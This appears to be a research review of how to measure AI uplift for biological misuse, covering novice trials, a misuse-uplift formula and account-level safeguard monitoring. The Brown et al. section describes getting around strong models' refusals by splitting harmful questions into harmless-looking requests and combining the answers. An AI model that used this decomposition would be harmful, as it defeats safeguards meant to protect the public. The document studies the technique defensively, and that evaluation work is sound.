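The ratings do show that openly available abstracts discuss sensitive subjects and that the model can tell such papers from unrelated ones. It gave an average score of 1.16 to the papers selected by keyword and 0.02 to a random sample of the rest. It was less consistent on individual criteria. Agreement across the three runs reached the usual minimum for tentative conclusions on eight of the 17 criteria, but did not reach the standard for reliable conclusions on any of them.

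Sharma and colleagues say that they did not measure operational capability or show that the flagged papers are dangerous. Their method also can't detect a mosaic. The one step that a would-be attacker lacks might be in a paper with a low score, and some papers with high scores might repeat what textbooks already say. Rating every combination is impractical, since 52,713 papers form about 1.4 billion pairs, even before counting groups of three.

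A more practical approach is to start from a harmful task, list what a person would need for it, and identify the parts they could not get or do any other way. Reviewers could then concentrate on those parts, as Quist would have protected the keystone. Sharma and colleagues suggest something similar for publishing, in which everyone could read the abstracts but only verified researchers could read the detailed methods. That would leave most biology unrestricted, if reviewers can tell which methods matter.

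## How to measure the help that many answers give together

Starting from a harmful task and looking for the parts that a person could not otherwise do is also a good way to measure aggregated assistance. In order, an assessor should:

1. Define the whole task, including what counts as finishing it. Researchers can use a safe stand-in that needs similar skills, such as producing a harmless virus.
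2. Choose the user and the baseline. Novices and experts need different help, so each group needs a comparison with similar people who have only the internet or a weaker model.
3. Allow realistic time and several models, since an attacker could spend weeks on the task and consult whichever model helps most.
4. Score the finished task, and report success rates as well as ratios.
5. Find the steps that the model does not help with, by recording how far each person gets.
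6. Test safeguards on whole accounts as well as on single requests.

None of the studies below covers all six steps, so an assessor has to combine them.

### Why scores for single answers mislead

Suppose a task has five independent steps, and a person must succeed at all of them. A novice with a 50% chance at each step finishes the task 3.1% of the time (0.5⁵). If a model raises the chance at each step to 80%, the novice finishes 32.8% of the time. Scoring each step separately would show a 1.6-fold improvement, but the chance of finishing rises more than tenfold.

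Suppose that one of the five steps is a manual skill that the model can't teach, and success at it stays at 1%. The overall success rate then rises only from 0.06% to 0.41%. The average score per step still rises from 40% to 64%, which would look alarming in a table of results, even though fewer than one novice in 200 finishes. The ratio is misleading here too, because success becomes more than six times as likely but remains rare.

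In practice, the steps are rarely independent, since a careful person tends to do well at all of them. In the extreme case, the same people pass every step and everyone else fails every step, so the overall figures are 50% and 80%. People can also try again, and someone with a 1% chance per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. A step that people usually fail is therefore a serious obstacle only if each attempt is slow, expensive or risky, and a short trial can't show whether that is the case.

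### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues recruited 57 novices. Ten had backgrounds outside science and engineering, and each answered many questions, alternating between internet access alone and internet access plus models. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. Most of them did one longer task, with or without models. The study's eight task sets had time limits from 90 minutes to 13 hours. The models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

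Novices' overall accuracy was about 5% without models and just over 17% with them, or about three and a half times as high. The paper describes them as 4.16 times more accurate with models (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer in the two groups.

The results varied widely between tasks:

| Task | Novices without models | Novices with models | Experts without models |
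|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5% | 28% | 22% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10% | 41% | 31% |
| A biology coding task | 17% | 78% | no figure |
| Long-Form Virology | 58% | 53% | no figure |

Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four task sets that had an expert baseline. On the fourth, a molecular biology test, the experts scored 33% and the novices 25%. The comparison favors the novices because they had up to 90 minutes per task, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question.

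Models working alone often did better than novices who used them. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49%, almost twice the novices' score. The exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, where novices with models scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. A model's own score is therefore a poor guide to how much it will help a novice. Uplift could also grow without any new model if people became better at using existing ones.

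Long-Form Virology, the 13-hour task, most resembled a complete project, and it was the only task set on which models made no significant difference. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because they gave every participant the key research paper, so nobody had to find it. If so, the result shows how much uplift depends on the baseline. But the instructions also left out a section that the marking scheme required, so the researchers had to drop three of the ten criteria for one part.

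The trial gives only limited evidence about combining models. Gemini 2.5 Pro handled a third of all messages, and about half of the participants with access to models expressed uncertainty when comparing models' answers. But shares of messages don't show how participants divided a task among models.

The paper also reports that 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards. The figure is based on what participants wrote about their work, so it is weaker evidence than a count of refusals. Many of the questions may not have been the kind that models refuse. Brown and colleagues found that two Claude models answered more than 99.9% of the questions in a leading misuse dataset. However, two of the four models that Zhang and colleagues tested alone refused most or all of the prompts in the long virology task.

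### Novices in a laboratory

The first controlled trials found little uplift, even on written tasks. In early 2024, RAND reported no significant difference between attack plans that teams wrote with a language model and those written with the internet alone. OpenAI then tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. On a ten-point scale, access to the model raised the biologists' accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant.

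Later that year, Aidan Peppin and colleagues reviewed the field in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. They concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk, and criticized much of the research as speculative, immature in its methods or hard to check. This criticism also makes their conclusion less reassuring, because weak studies can't show that a model is safe. The results are now mostly of historical interest, since they concern much less capable models than today's.

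By early 2025, o3 was outscoring 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a research organization that tests AI models. It was still unclear whether a novice could use such answers to do laboratory work. The research group Active Site tested this in a trial, which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

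Over eight weeks, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone on five tasks, using a harmless virus, that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The others could also use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. Staff set goals but gave no protocols, and participants could retry as often as they liked.

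The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) did, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The planners had expected success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. Because so few people finished, the trial had little power to detect a difference, and its result does not show that models are useless. Even if models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of finding a significant effect.

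Hong and colleagues also measured partial progress by tracking 22 steps within the tasks. A larger share of the group with models than of the group without them completed every step except the last one in DNA assembly. In cell growing, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The researchers pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

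Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that they needed to see techniques demonstrated. However, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) traced the participants' difficulties to a cause other than a lack of tacit knowledge, after reviewing the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND.

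DNA assembly begins with choosing which pieces of DNA to join and by what method, which takes no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people with models who requested materials as choosing correctly. But many had requested a mix of right and wrong pieces, and then used the wrong ones. By the last attempt, only 33 were using the right pieces, 29 of those were also using a suitable method, and 12 succeeded.

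So the success rate for the hands-on part could be as high as 12 in 29 (41%), rather than the 12 in 56 (21%) that the earlier count implied. If better advice had brought all 60 people to that point and 41% had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes. That is probably too optimistic, because people who chose the wrong pieces may also have been less skilled at the bench. Still, wrong advice seems to have been an important obstacle, and a newer model can remove it without teaching anyone a manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

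This also makes the two trials easier to reconcile. Both used models of the same generation, and the participants at a computer made large gains but still got most hard questions wrong. A wrong answer that loses one mark in a test can spoil all the work that follows in a laboratory.

An uplift ratio measured in a laboratory should not be read as a ratio of risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a hypothetical fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak, though this is a judgement and not a measurement.

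### A formula for misuse uplift

Trials with people are slow, so Brown and colleagues built an automated test. It represents an attacker who has a weak model that answers anything and access to a strong model that refuses harmful requests. They define misuse uplift as

Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T)

where T is a set of harmful tasks, r_attack is the share that the attacker completes with the strong model's help, and r_weak is the share that the weak model completes alone. If the weak model completes 20% of the tasks and the attacker completes 50% with help, the uplift is 30 percentage points.

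The researchers applied this to 50 multiple-choice biology questions. They compared each strong model's score when asked directly with the score that the weak model reached by combining the strong model's answers to harmless-looking requests:

| Strong model | Asked directly | Combined answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1% | 51% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 74% |
| o3-mini | 78% | 81% |

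The gap was widest for the models that refused most often. Single-answer scoring would therefore be least accurate for the models that looked safest. On less harmful questions, which the strong model would answer, combining answers gave worse results than asking it directly. This suggests that the gain came from getting around refusals, not from asking more questions.

The gap between the two columns does not measure the uplift, because a refusal scores zero, while a guess at a multiple-choice question is sometimes right. Part of the rise from 1% to 51% therefore requires no knowledge. The formula avoids this problem by subtracting the weak model's score. However, the researchers kept only questions that weak models, including the one in the main test, usually got wrong, which lowers the baseline and raises the measured uplift. An attacker with a stronger freely available model would also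 start from a higher baseline.

The answer key is uncertain too, since the researchers counted an answer as correct when several strong models agreed on it. Recognizing the right option is also much easier than completing a project, where nobody supplies the options and mistakes accumulate. The test is good evidence that refusing single requests can fail to prevent help that builds up over many answers, but it does not measure how much closer anyone would get to a weapon.

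### Testing safeguards on whole accounts

Brown and colleagues also tested whether a provider could spot this kind of misuse. They scored each detector by the chance that it would rate a random harmful item as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

An off-the-shelf safety filter that checked one request at a time scored 0.60. Training it on examples of the same attack raised the score to 0.76. The researchers then tried account-level monitoring that keeps only the most suspicious requests from each user's history. This raised the trained filter's score only slightly, to 0.79, but raised a larger general-purpose model's score from 0.71 to 0.86. Monitoring the whole account thus helped more when the model was good at reasoning about it.

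Even so, false alarms increased sharply when harmful requests made up a small share of an account's activity. Attackers are also rare, which adds to the problem. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, ten of which are harmful, and its monitor catches 80% of harmful accounts while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It will flag eight harmful accounts and about 10,000 innocent ones. The system that Brown and colleagues tested blocks users once it flags them, but at these rates a provider would need further checks before blocking anyone.

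The accounts in the test were also artificial, assembled from requests derived from two sets of questions, one that models usually refuse and one that they usually answer. Ordinary customers mostly ask about unrelated things, so they should be easier to clear, but a biologist with a legitimate project might look much more suspicious than any account in the test. To measure how well its own monitoring performs, a developer would have to run simulated attackers through it alongside real traffic.

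### What developers measure

Developers run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can perform, or help with, tasks that could cause severe harm. The thresholds in these evaluations already refer to the combined help a model gives. Anthropic's CB-1 level covers models that could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Its CB-2 level covers models that could replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 places the model at CB-1 but not CB-2, with some uncertainty. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reaches the same view of that later model, which shared several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

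OpenAI uses the levels High and Critical, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate set of biological evaluations for each. The company rated both GPT-6.2 models High for biological and chemical capability, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

Many of the tests are narrower than the thresholds. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a specialized life-sciences model, lists questions about laboratory protocols, troubleshooting and virology. Some newer tests come closer to a whole task. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) highlights a test in which an outside company measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out by itself. In another, the model predicted the outcomes of 21 unpublished experiments. These tests measure what a model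 can do alone. The trial of novices at a computer showed that this can differ greatly from what a person achieves with the model.

Tests of safeguards have also moved beyond single answers. Anthropic reported results for Opus 5.5 on both single requests and longer conversations. Compared with Claude Opus 5, the model's rate of harmless responses to single requests fell slightly, but its handling of conversations about biological weapons improved. Tests with long conversations are closer to real misuse than tests with single questions, but they still don't measure the help a person collects over many sessions.

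Outside testers can test the layers of protection separately. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) examined versions of the model with different safeguards switched on. With the external biological filters off, an early version rarely refused requests for help evading screening, although versions with full safeguards refused them all. Testing only the fully safeguarded versions would not have shown that this protection depended on a single layer. OpenAI then supplied an update that refused every such request even without the filters.

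Time limits what such tests can cover. SecureBio had 18 days between first access and its final report, whereas participants in Active Site's trial spent eight weeks in the laboratory, and the results appeared six months later. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* accepts that long trials don't fit release schedules and proposes running them separately, ideally every six months, to check whether the quicker tests still predict what people can do. It identifies the main obstacle as finding skilled staff rather than money.
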